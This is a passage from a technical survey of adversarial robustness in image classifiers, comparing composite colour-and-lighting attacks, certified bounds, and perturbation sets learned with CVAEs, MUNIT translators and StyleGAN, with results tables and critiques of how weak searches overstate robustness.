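| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet, GAT, random order | 60.0% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 25.2% |

The perceptual row shows a network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against a perceptual distance. On CIFAR-10, GAT lost very little accuracy under any single colour or lighting change, but its accuracy on unaltered images was so much lower that the ordinary network was still more accurate under all five non-pixel changes. On ImageNet, the ordinary network was more accurate under four of the five and practically level with GAT on hue. GAT would therefore be a poor choice for someone who expects only one such change at a time.

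Its advantage appears when the changes come together:

| Data and training | Five changes, random order | Five changes, learned order | All six, random order | All six, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual | 28.9% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GAT, random order | 69.9% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
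| CIFAR-10, GAT, learned order | 69.9% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 31.2% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, GAT, random order | 43.5% | 38.9% | 18.5% | 11.8% |

Against the five changes other than pixel changes, GAT improved accuracy over ordinary training by about 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, while L-infinity training left networks less robust than ordinary training. Adding pixel changes to the chain reduced every network's accuracy to 22% or less under the learned order. Learning the order during training made little difference against the five changes but added three points against all six.

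To test whether the search matters, Hsiung and colleagues made a copy of the CIFAR-10 training set with random changes in random orders, then ran ordinary adversarial training on it. The best network, a WideResNet-34, had 47.5% accuracy against the five changes and 9.8% against all six, both under the learned order. GAT reached 66.7% and 21.9% on the same architecture. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of searching, because the random changes stayed the same throughout training. Drawing new random changes in every pass, or using the worst of ten draws, would have been fairer.

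The hue results also suggest that the attack may be too weak. It searches the whole colour wheel, yet it fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on only 14.4% of the images the network had labelled correctly. In Hosseini and Poovendran's tests, a single random hue shift caused errors on more than 14% of images. The networks differ, and this one may be less sensitive to hue. But the search takes large steps, about 64 degrees around the wheel in training, so it could easily miss a narrow range of harmful hues. Testing each image at every whole degree would show whether it does, and would require 360 evaluations per image.

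### How weak searches overstate robustness

The chained attack became stronger between versions of the work. Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, reported 16.1% accuracy for the L-infinity network of Mądry and colleagues against all six changes. With the revised attack and the same permitted ranges, its accuracy was 3.7%. The accuracy of a network trained with TRADES fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. The clean accuracies match between the two versions, so these are almost certainly the same networks, and most of their apparent robustness came from the earlier attack's weaker search.

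Attacks can also fail to find the worst case in well-studied sets. The perceptually trained network in the table above had 41.2% accuracy under 20 gradient steps in the L-infinity ball, but 30.2% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks on pixel values.

A weak search during training leaves the network less robust, because it learns from images that are not hard enough. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against Wasserstein perturbations and tested them with three attacks. The network trained with a stronger search kept 56.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for the one trained with the approximate projection. On MNIST, with a larger radius, the figures were 59.7% and 0.6%. A network can also learn to make the search fail while staying just as easy to fool, for example by flattening the loss around the usual starting points. Testing with the same search used in training would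 not reveal this.

A fine grid is the obvious test for perturbations with up to three parameters, and halving its spacing shows whether accuracy is still falling. With more parameters, it is safer to run several kinds of search and count an image as an error if any of them finds a version that the network misclassifies. The number of draws, steps and restarts should increase until accuracy stops falling. At least one search should differ from the one used in training, and every search should attack the finished network, including any filter or vote that is part of the defence.

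The tester also has to check that every image that fools the network belongs to the set. Some of Wu and colleagues' attacks produced pixel values above 1, which image files can't store. Correcting these images raised the measured accuracy of an MNIST network from 42.6% to 63.4% at a radius of 0.1, so the uncorrected attack had made the network look much less robust than it was.

Hsiung and colleagues ranked ten leading networks from RobustBench twice, once by accuracy under AutoAttack and once by accuracy under the chained attack. The rank correlation was below 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order, and they concluded that tests in Lp balls give an incomplete picture. But the rankings from the random and learned versions of the chained attack had a correlation of only 0.16. With ten networks and such an unstable ranking, the experiment is weak evidence on whether Lp tests rank networks correctly.

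### Certified bounds

Attacks give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A lower bound comes from certificates, which prove for individual images that no perturbation in the set changes the predicted label.

One approach finds upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value as the transformation's parameters vary, then works out what the network could output for any image within those bounds. When an image is rotated, a pixel near a thin line may go from dark to bright and back within a few degrees. Straight-line bounds have to enclose all of these values, so they allow a much larger set of images than rotation can produce. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several straight pieces, which can follow the pixel values more closely. The paper covers rotation, shifts, scaling and shearing.

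Randomized smoothing bases the prediction on many random transformations, as in the viewpoint certificate of Ruan and colleagues. The classifier returns the most common label. If the parameter is additive, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p above one half, the vote provably stays the same for any parameter change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

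where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 10 degrees and p = 0.9, R is 12.8 degrees. For rotations this is only approximate, because turning a picture twice blurs it slightly more than turning it once, and a real certificate must allow for that difference.

Wang and colleagues collected results for CIFAR-10, which show how far certificates can fall short of a grid search:

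| Method | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 30° | Scaling up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG (pixel bounds) | 62.5% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| TSS (smoothing) | 70.6% | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| Grid search | 74.8% | 66.4% | 63.4% |

The certified figures come from earlier papers and may not all refer to the same network, but the pixel-bound method declines too steeply on wider ranges for differences between networks to be the main reason. Smoothing comes within five points of the grid, but it takes about 1,200 seconds per ImageNet picture for a single parameter, and its certificate covers the vote, not the underlying network.

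*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that explicit formulas cannot capture changes such as different weather or facial features, so it describes changes with text prompts and certifies robustness in the internal space where the model compares images and text. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies classifiers that first predict recognizable concepts and then derive the label from them. It certifies robustness to geometric changes by adding Gaussian noise to an image generator's internal variables, and to changes of meaning by flipping concepts at random. A certificate that relies on a generator covers only the images that the generator can produce.

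## Perturbation sets learned from paired images

The fog formula needs a distance for every pixel, and the lighting renderer needs a three-dimensional model of each object. Wong and Kolter avoid both requirements by learning the perturbation set from pairs of images. In each pair, x is a reference image and x̃ is the same scene after some change, such as a room under a different lamp. The changes don't have to be harmful to any network, and nobody has to describe them with equations. (Other methods train a generator without pairs, from separate collections of clean and altered images.)

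### From pairs to a perturbation set

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE, which combines three networks. The encoder receives both images and summarizes the change between them as a list of numbers, the latent code z. For each number it gives a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. The prior network receives only x and gives its own means μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x), which predict the codes that are plausible for that image. The decoder G takes x and a code and produces an altered image. Training adjusts all three networks to maximize

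$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x,\tilde x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\,|\,z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

where q(z|x, x̃) is the encoder's distribution over codes and p(z|x) is the prior network's. The first term rises as the decoder reproduces x̃ more closely. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. Without it, the encoder could put the codes anywhere, and there would be no way to tell from x alone which codes produce realistic changes.

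A new image needs only the prior network and the decoder. Its perturbation set contains the decoder's outputs for all codes in a ball around the prior mean:

$$S(x)=\{G(x,\ \mu(x)+u\odot\sigma(x)) : \|u\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

The vector u is the nuisance parameter, measured in standard deviations of the prior. For example, if one number in the code has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a radius of 3 lets it range from 0.4 to 1.6 when the other numbers stay at their means.

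Wong and Kolter choose the radius ε by encoding validation pairs, measuring how far each mean code is from the prior mean, and taking the largest distance. They prefer a perturbation set that is too large to one that leaves out real changes. But one unusual pair can then determine the radius for every image. In their CIFAR-10 experiment the radius is 28, although three quarters of the codes are within 10.2 of the prior mean.

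Adversarial training then runs gradient ascent on u. If a step takes u outside the ball, the projection shortens it to length ε. As with other parametric sets, the ascent can stop at a poor local maximum.

### Two tests of quality

An Lp ball contains exactly the images its definition allows, but a learned set may miss real changes or include unrealistic ones. Wong and Kolter define two properties for checking a learned set against pairs of images, including pairs the generator hasn't trained on.

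The *necessary subset* property holds for a pair (x, x̃) with error δ if S(x) contains an image x′ such that

$$d(x',\tilde x)<\delta$$

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. Adversarial training depends on this property.

The *sufficient likelihood* property concerns random draws. It holds at level δ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\epsilon}\big[p(\tilde x\,|\,z,x)\big]\ge\delta$$

where p_ε is the prior cut off at radius ε. A set with this property gives real changes a high probability, as data augmentation requires.

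Neither property limits how bad the worst image in the set can be. A set of all possible images would satisfy the first property with zero error, although the original label would no longer fit most of them. It would do badly on the second property, because random draws would almost never resemble x̃. But a set with mostly good draws and a few images that no longer fit the label could satisfy both.

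Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, using changes with a known formula. For rotated, rescaled and shifted digits, the closest member of the learned set had an error of 0.11. For pixel noise in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3, the error was 0.25 to 0.27. The KL divergence, which roughly measures how much information the code must carry about the change, was about 22 for the geometric changes and about 600 for the noise. The method suits structured changes better because independent noise in hundreds of pixels has no short description.

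One altered copy of each digit gave about the same error as an unlimited supply of fresh alterations, and five copies per digit were enough to match it on the other measures. Even one copy per digit requires tens of thousands of pairs, because MNIST has 60,000 training digits.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Wong and Kolter prove that good training gives a CVAE the first property. Suppose that for a pair (x, x̃) the first term of the training objective is at least R, and the i-th of the k numbers in the code contributes at most Kᵢ/2 to the KL divergence. Choose a share α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that contains 1 − α of the probability of a standard normal distribution in k dimensions. Theorem 1 states that there is a code z with

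$$\left\|\frac{z-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right\|_2\le\epsilon,\qquad \|G(x,z)-\tilde x\|_2^2\le\delta$$

where

$$\epsilon=Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i},\qquad \delta=-\frac{2R+m\log(2\pi)}{1-\alpha}$$

Here m is the number of pixel values, and B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach 0. In words, the learned set of radius ε contains an image whose squared distance from the real altered image is at most δ.

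In the formula for δ, the numerator, with its minus sign, is an upper limit on the decoder's average squared error when it reconstructs x̃ from the encoder's codes. If that limit is 2 and α is one half, δ is 4. If every code in a ball with half the probability gave an error above 4, the average would be above 2, so some code in the ball must give an error of 4 or less. The formula for ε then bounds how far that code can be from the prior mean, since the outputs of the encoder and the prior network may differ.

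The theorem guarantees one good code for a pair on which the CVAE reaches these thresholds. It doesn't guarantee that the CVAE will do equally well on new images, or that the CVAE can imitate a type of change missing from its training pairs. It also doesn't limit the other images in the set. Wong and Kolter illustrate this last point with an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike. A spike of height 10 extending 0.01 either side of zero raises the average error under a standard normal distribution by only about 0.04. Random draws would rarely land on the spike, but an attack would search for it.

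The theorem also requires a larger radius than the experiments use. Their lighting model, described below, has 256 numbers in its code and an average KL divergence of 65.8. With α at one half, r is about 16 and the square-root term is about 11.5, so the theorem needs a radius of at least 27, while the experiments use 17. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this smaller set, and the evidence for it is the error measured on test images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* likewise notes that the theoretical guarantees depend on favourable optimization conditions.

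Theorem 2 gives a similar bound for random draws, which supports the second property. This bound multiplies δ by a factor that grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ, so it is probably too loose to be useful for a realistic model.

Whether a small error on test pairs amounts to coverage of natural variation is a further question.

### Twelve corruptions in one set

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used the benchmark's 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions at the highest severity but left out the three kinds of noise. This gave 12 altered copies of each picture, or 600,000 pairs before they set some aside for validation. They acknowledge that Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corruptions for testing. A gradient search for the closest member of the learned set left an average error of 0.006. The error was 0.007 when they paired corrupted pictures with each other instead of with the clean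 original.

All 12 corruptions are already implemented in code, so a learned set isn't strictly necessary here, but it covers all of them and the blends between them with one differentiable model. For example, moving through the latent space can gradually turn fog into defocus blur and then into pixelation.

The researchers trained one classifier directly on the corrupted images, one on random draws from the learned set and one on adversarial examples from that set. The adversarial training used seven gradient steps at the full radius of 28. The held-out test used Gaussian blur, spatter and a change in saturation, which were absent from training. The last two columns of the table give robust accuracy under an attack of 50 gradient steps within the learned set.

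| Training | Unaltered | 12 corruptions | Held-out corruptions | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Learned set, random draws | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Learned set, adversarial | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
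| L2 ball | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| L-infinity ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

On the held-out corruptions, adversarial training on the learned set scored 4.9 points higher than training on the corrupted pictures. Training on random draws from the learned set accounts for 4.6 of those points, and searching for the worst case adds only 0.3. On the 12 corruptions used in training, the search gave slightly lower accuracy than random draws.

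The random draws may help because they are more varied than the original corrupted pictures, which were all at the highest severity. The learned set also contains blends and milder changes. The accuracy gap on unaltered images, 94.5% against 90.6%, is consistent with this explanation. Training on clean pictures and all five severities would have been a useful control, because it might have closed much of that gap without a generator.

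The held-out test is also fairly easy. Each of the three corruptions shares a category with several that the networks trained on. For example, Gaussian blur is in the same category as defocus blur, and spatter is in the same category as snow and frost. In the last three rows of the table, methods with no access to the corrupted pictures reached 80% to 83%. Those rows are only a rough comparison, because the networks for the two Lp balls were ready-made and the AugMix network did worse than its published results. AugMix is a data augmentation method that blends several randomly altered copies of a picture.

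The adversarial search made more difference under attack. At a radius of 10.2, robust accuracy was 17.8% after training on corrupted pictures, 43.4% after training on random draws and 55.6% after adversarial training. A random draw spreads its length over about 500 latent dimensions, while an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in the few that do the most damage. But this test uses the same generator as the training, so it shows robustness to that generator's images and not necessarily to real fog or snow.

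A latent radius is also hard to interpret, because a larger radius adds new kinds of corruption as well as stronger versions of the same ones. Wong and Kolter found that a radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. The network's accuracy at a radius of 3.9 therefore mostly measures robustness to blur and compression.

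Randomized smoothing, which classifies a picture by a vote over random codes, gave weaker results. With the most noise, it certified 39.4% of the pictures at a radius of 3.9 and none at 10.2. That noise level can certify a radius of 10.2 only if all 10,000 random versions of a picture receive the same label, which never happened. Accuracy on the held-out corruptions fell to 65.0%, below that of the ordinary network, so the certified robustness did not extend to them.

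### Lighting in real photographs

In the second large experiment, Wong and Kolter learned the perturbation set from photographs instead of computer-generated changes. They used the Multi-Illumination dataset, which contains about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No condition counts as the clean one, so they paired the photographs of each scene at random. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper, and accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly.

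The learned set approximated the real photographs of the 30 test scenes with an average error of 0.006. After brief further training, the same architecture handled images with 16 times as many pixels at an error of 0.009. The experiments on material labels used the smallest image size, about 125 by 187 pixels.

The first column of results gives accuracy on the real photographs, and the others give accuracy under attack. The three radii include 50%, 75% and 100% of the validation codes.

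| Training | Real lighting | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting angle | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| Real lighting variations | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Learned set, random draws | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Learned set, adversarial | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Adversarial training reached 35.4% accuracy at the full radius, compared with 27.1% for training on the real lighting variations. Its accuracy on the real photographs was lower, at 41.7% against 45.2%, so training directly on the photographs gives better labels under everyday lighting. The robust network is more accurate only when the lighting is unusually harmful, and at a radius of 7.35 its advantage is just 1.4 points.

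Random draws from the learned set did worse than the real photographs in every column, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. This is probably because 25 real lighting conditions per scene already provide plenty of variety, so the generator adds little and its errors do some harm. The real CIFAR-10 data contained each corruption at only one severity.

Some of the gain at a radius of 17 may also have little practical value. Wong and Kolter observe that attacks at this radius begin to cast dark shadows that obscure objects. If a shadow hides a surface, even a person may be unable to name the material, and a network trained on such images may be learning to guess it from the surroundings. The test scenes were new, but their lighting came from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how the network handles other kinds of lighting.

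Randomized smoothing certified 12.4% of pixels at a radius of 7.35. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly on the real photographs, fewer than the network trained under a single lighting angle did.

### Proofs over a learned set

Smoothing gives probabilistic certificates for a vote over random codes. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) combine the decoder and classifier into one network, with the latent code as its input, to get a deterministic proof for the classifier itself. If no code within the radius changes the label, the classifier is correct on every image in the learned set.

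The decoder makes verification difficult because its last layer usually applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, while many verification tools handle only functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, which allows some outputs that the real network can't produce. They then search for a code that would fool the classifier within these limits. If there is none, the proof is complete. If they find one, they check it on the real network. If it doesn't fool the real network, they use a bent line to tighten the limits where they were too loose, then search again. In one MNIST test, this raised the average provable radius from 0.139 to 0.157.

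They used this method on small networks with ordinary training. For each type of change, they selected 100 test images that the network labelled correctly and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The number of successful proofs at each latent radius was:

| Dataset and change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
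| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

These radii are small. Even when the code has two numbers, a ball of radius 0.5 contains less than 15% of the prior's probability, and the share shrinks quickly as the code gets longer. The rows are also hard to compare, because each change has its own generator and the same radius may allow a strong shear but only faint blur. A missing proof may mean either that the network fails or that time ran out.

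Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on sheared digits. At a radius of 0.1, they certified 62.4% of images for an ordinary network, 73.8% for one trained against small pixel changes and 86.6% for one trained on random draws from a learned model of shear. Training on the known type of change helped more than general adversarial training, even without a search for the worst case. Networks with similar average accuracy can still differ widely in the share of images certified. A network trained by invariant risk minimization had 78.7% accuracy on generated shears, close to the 79.5% of the network trained against pixel changes, but only 37.0% of its images were certified.

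Progress on this kind of proof seems slow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a benchmark in which tools must prove that an MNIST classifier is correct on every image in a learned set of sheared digits. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the same benchmark in the same terms. The networks have fewer than a million parameters, and a simple formula can describe shear exactly. The 2025 competition also includes an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but only for changes to pixel values.

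A failed proof can still be useful because it may produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. A person can then inspect the image to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, a check that Wu and colleagues recommend.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) shows how difficult certification is on larger problems. It applies smoothing through a generator to photographs of 200 bird species. When the smoothing randomly flipped the generator's ten yes-or-no concepts, both classifiers had a certified accuracy of only 1.00% to 1.75% against one further flip by an attacker. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the latent space changed 24% of one classifier's predictions and 29% of the other's. Some of the changed predictions may not be mistakes, because related species can look very similar and the noise may have altered the features that identify the bird.

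Another obstacle is that photographs of the same street in different conditions are expensive to collect, as Wu and colleagues point out. For snow or fog, the photographer has to return to the same spot in different weather, and by then the cars, people and shadows will have moved. A CVAE trained on such pairs would also learn those differences, and the perturbation set would include them. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* makes the broader objection that a generator needs enough data from the right domain for every type of change. Its text prompts avoid this requirement, but its certificates then depend on how well a prompt's wording matches the way real images vary.

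## Training with image-to-image translation models

Separate collections of sunny and snowy street photographs are much easier to gather than matching pairs. Robey and colleagues build a perturbation set from two such unpaired collections. Their approach, model-based robust deep learning, first trains a translator to turn clear pictures into snowy ones, then trains a classifier on the translator's output.

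### Separating content from style

The translator is MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation), an existing method for giving pictures from one collection the look of another. It describes each picture with a content code, which holds what the two collections share, such as the shape of a road sign, and a style code, which holds what varies within one collection, such as how much snow is falling. Each collection has its own encoder, which splits a picture into the two codes, and its own decoder, which rebuilds a picture from them.

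To add snow to a clear picture x, MUNIT keeps the content code c(x), replaces the style with a random snowy style d, and uses the snowy decoder:

$$G(x,d)=\mathrm{Dec}_{\text{snow}}\big(c(x),\,d\big)$$

Nobody labels the pictures or describes snow to the network. Training combines four requirements:

- Decoding a picture's own two codes must return the picture.
- Encoding a translated picture must return the content code that went into it.
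- Encoding a translated picture must also return the style code that went into it.
- A second network, the discriminator, must be unable to tell translated pictures from real ones.

The first requirement has ten times the weight of each of the others. A random style carries no information about x, so any information about x that remains after translation must come from the content code.

The style code is the nuisance parameter. Robey and colleagues use two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones, and let each range from −1 to 1. MUNIT trains on styles sampled from a standard normal distribution, where all eight numbers fall in that range less than 5% of the time, so the perturbation set excludes most of the styles MUNIT has learned to produce. It also normally excludes the clear original, because the snowy decoder adds snow to every image. The classifier therefore trains on the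 original images as well.

### Three ways to choose the style

Robey and colleagues propose three algorithms, which differ only in how they pick d:

- Model-based data augmentation draws styles at random and trains on all of the resulting pictures, usually three per original.
- Model-based robust training draws several styles, usually ten, and trains on those with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training runs gradient ascent on the style code, usually for ten steps, and clips each number to its range.

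Engstrom and colleagues chose the worst of ten rotations separately for each image. The worst-of-ten version of model-based robust training is weaker because its pseudocode adds up the loss over a whole batch and keeps the round of draws with the highest total. In a batch of 64 images, hard and easy draws largely cancel out. If losses vary independently and follow a normal distribution, choosing per image raises the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, while choosing per batch raises it by about 0.2. The gradient version always starts from an all-zeros style code and never restarts, so it may keep climbing to the same local peak.

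### Severities, classes and datasets the translator never saw

CURE-TSR is a collection of traffic sign pictures with added snow, rain, haze and other damage at five levels. Robey and colleagues trained a translator from undamaged pictures to level 2, used it to train a classifier on labelled undamaged pictures, and tested the classifier on levels 3 to 5. The two comparison methods, ordinary training and L-infinity adversarial training, had labelled pictures from both level 0 and level 2. The accuracies at level 5 were:

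| Damage | Ordinary | L-infinity | Translator, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

At level 3, the lead over the better comparison method was only 0.1 points for haze and 1.5 for snow, but at level 5 it was 16.7 for haze and 8.9 for snow. Training with a translator of mild snow therefore helped most in heavy snow. Part of the benefit may come from variety, because the translator makes new pictures in every pass through the data, while the comparison methods reuse the same level-2 pictures. The test also changes only the severity of the damage, since each classifier was trained and tested on the same kind.

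In another experiment, the translators learned five ImageNet-C corruptions on ten ImageNet classes, and the classifiers were trained and tested on 50 other classes. Compared with ordinary training, training on random draws from the translator raised accuracy from 20.9% to 31.1% in snow, from 26.9% to 53.0% under brightness changes and from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog. AugMix did better in fog, at 29.1%, but scored only 1.1% in snow, 0.7% under contrast changes and 0.6% under brightness changes. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so these last three figures probably come from a fault in the comparison.

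The hardest test of a translator is to use it on a different dataset. The table shows accuracy on the altered test pictures of the new dataset:

| Translator learned on | Classifier's dataset | Change | Ordinary | Random draws | Worst of ten | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Background colour | 69.3% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 76.1% |
| MNIST | K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | Background colour | 47.9% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 86.8% |
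| GTSRB | CURE-TSR | Darkening | 47.6% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet-C | CURE-TSR | Snow | 52.0% | 62.2% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-C | CURE-TSR | Brightening | 41.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 47.5% |

The large gains are for simple changes or closely related datasets. Background colour has an exact formula with three numbers, and GTSRB and CURE-TSR both show traffic signs. The snow results are more informative. With a translator trained on CURE-TSR's own snow, random draws raised accuracy from the same 52.0% to 74.5%. The translator from ImageNet-C gave less than half that gain, which suggests that it had learned how snow looks in one dataset as well as something about snow in general.

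Translators can also be chained to handle pictures with two kinds of damage. Robey and colleagues passed each picture through two separately trained translators, which raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2% under reduced contrast and fog, and from 53.3% to 58.3% under brightness and snow. Both translators received the same style code, so the chain could not vary the strength of the two changes independently.

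Most of these tests use computer-generated corruptions. The exceptions are the brightness and contrast tests on SVHN house numbers and GTSRB signs, for which Robey and colleagues sorted real photographs into dark and bright, or low and high contrast. A classifier trained only on dark house numbers labelled 30.5% of bright ones correctly, and worst-of-ten training with a translator raised this to 70.9%. On GTSRB, gradient ascent raised the corresponding accuracy from 40.3% to 64.8%. These gains are large, but the translator had seen unlabelled bright photographs, and a one-parameter brightness formula, which the comparison did not include, might have done as well.

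Robey and colleagues conclude that random sampling generally beats gradient ascent, the opposite of the usual result for small pixel changes, but their evidence is mixed. Across seven changes for which the translator and classifier used the same dataset, gradient ascent gave the best accuracy on three. On SVHN brightness, ten steps of gradient ascent gave 52.2%, compared with 70.9% for training on the worst of ten random samples. In a separate experiment on the same change, one gradient step gave 81.9% and ten gave 75.7%. The two results for ten steps differ by more than 20 points with no stated reason, so small gaps between the algorithms are weak evidence that one is better.

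*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* later extends the approach to unnamed changes. It trains MUNIT translators on images from several sources, such as tissue slides from different hospitals, and the classifier must then classify images from a new source.

### Snow and rain on traffic signs

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, repeated the comparison of the three algorithms with five training runs for each. They used CURE-TSR pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 19,610 undamaged ones for training and 3,334 for testing at each severity. The classifier had only four layers, and the translator was again of the MUNIT type. Their random-draw method used one draw per picture, and the other two used ten draws or ten gradient steps. With the generated damage in training also set to severity 5, the average accuracies at severity 5 were:

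| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 70% | 57.9% |
| L-infinity | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Translator, one random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Translator, worst of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Translator, gradient ascent | 75.8% | 62.8% |

In snow, searching for the worst style by gradient ascent made no measurable difference compared with drawing one style at random (95% confidence interval for the gap −1.3 to 1.9 points, p = 0.65). All three translator methods clearly beat training without a translator.

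For rain, the severity used in training mattered more than the search method. When the generated rain was only at severity 2, accuracy on the heaviest rain rose to 66.1% with random draws and 70.2% with gradient ascent, higher than after training on heavy rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the corruption. Mild rain may have worked better because heavy rain hides so much of a tiny sign that the translator can't keep the sign legible.

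The gap between 66.1% and 70.2% is statistically significant (p = 0.016), with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 7.2 points, but it is only modest evidence that the search helps. This was one of four tests, two of accuracy and two of how well the networks' confidence matched their accuracy, and the other three found no significant difference. A standard correction for four tests would require p below 0.0125. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also compared the best version of each method at severity 5, which introduces some selection bias. If the five runs shared one translator, the p-value doesn't reflect how much a newly trained translator would change the result.

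The translators also made the networks less overconfident. In the heaviest snow, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was about 20 percentage points with a translator and 30 to 32 without one.

Gradient ascent took the longest to train, followed by worst of ten, one random draw, L-infinity training and ordinary training. Surprisingly, one random draw took longer than L-infinity training, which takes ten gradient steps on the pixels. This is probably because the translator is much larger than the four-layer classifier, so one pass through it takes more computation than several passes through the classifier. With a large classifier, the order of those two could reverse. Starting gradient ascent from a random style or from the worst of ten did no better than plain gradient ascent under severe damage, and the second hybrid takes as much computation as worst of ten and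 gradient ascent combined.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested only one dataset, two corruptions and a small network, which they list as limitations. Each translator had also learned the corruption used in the test, whereas AugMix and L-infinity training used no information about it. The researchers left out the original AugMix method's consistency loss, which put AugMix at a further disadvantage. In their earlier study on brightness and contrast, AugMix matched or beat the translators on accuracy.

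### Mixing styles with StyleGAN

MUNIT needs a second collection of images that shows the change. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2019) instead takes the variation from a single collection. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine detail, with a separate style code for each level. In portraits, the coarse codes control features such as pose, and the fine codes mainly control colour. The paper's method, AdvMix, keeps a picture's coarse codes and searches for fine codes that make the classifier fail.

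StyleGAN generates pictures from codes, so AdvMix must first find codes for each real photograph. It adjusts a set of codes until the generated picture matches the photograph in both its pixels and another network's activations. An extra term favours codes that still give a similar picture after their fine part has been swapped. The adversarial search then starts from five random fine styles and adjusts each to increase the loss, changing each number by at most 0.03. This is close to choosing the worst of five random styles, with some local refinement.

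An experiment on coloured digits shows when such a search is worth its cost. The digits were red, green or blue, and the classifier was a simple linear model. Gowal and colleagues varied the share of red digits in the generator's training data, then compared AdvMix with random fine styles:

| Generator's training digits | Random styles | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Colours balanced | 88.6% | 85.1% |
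| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

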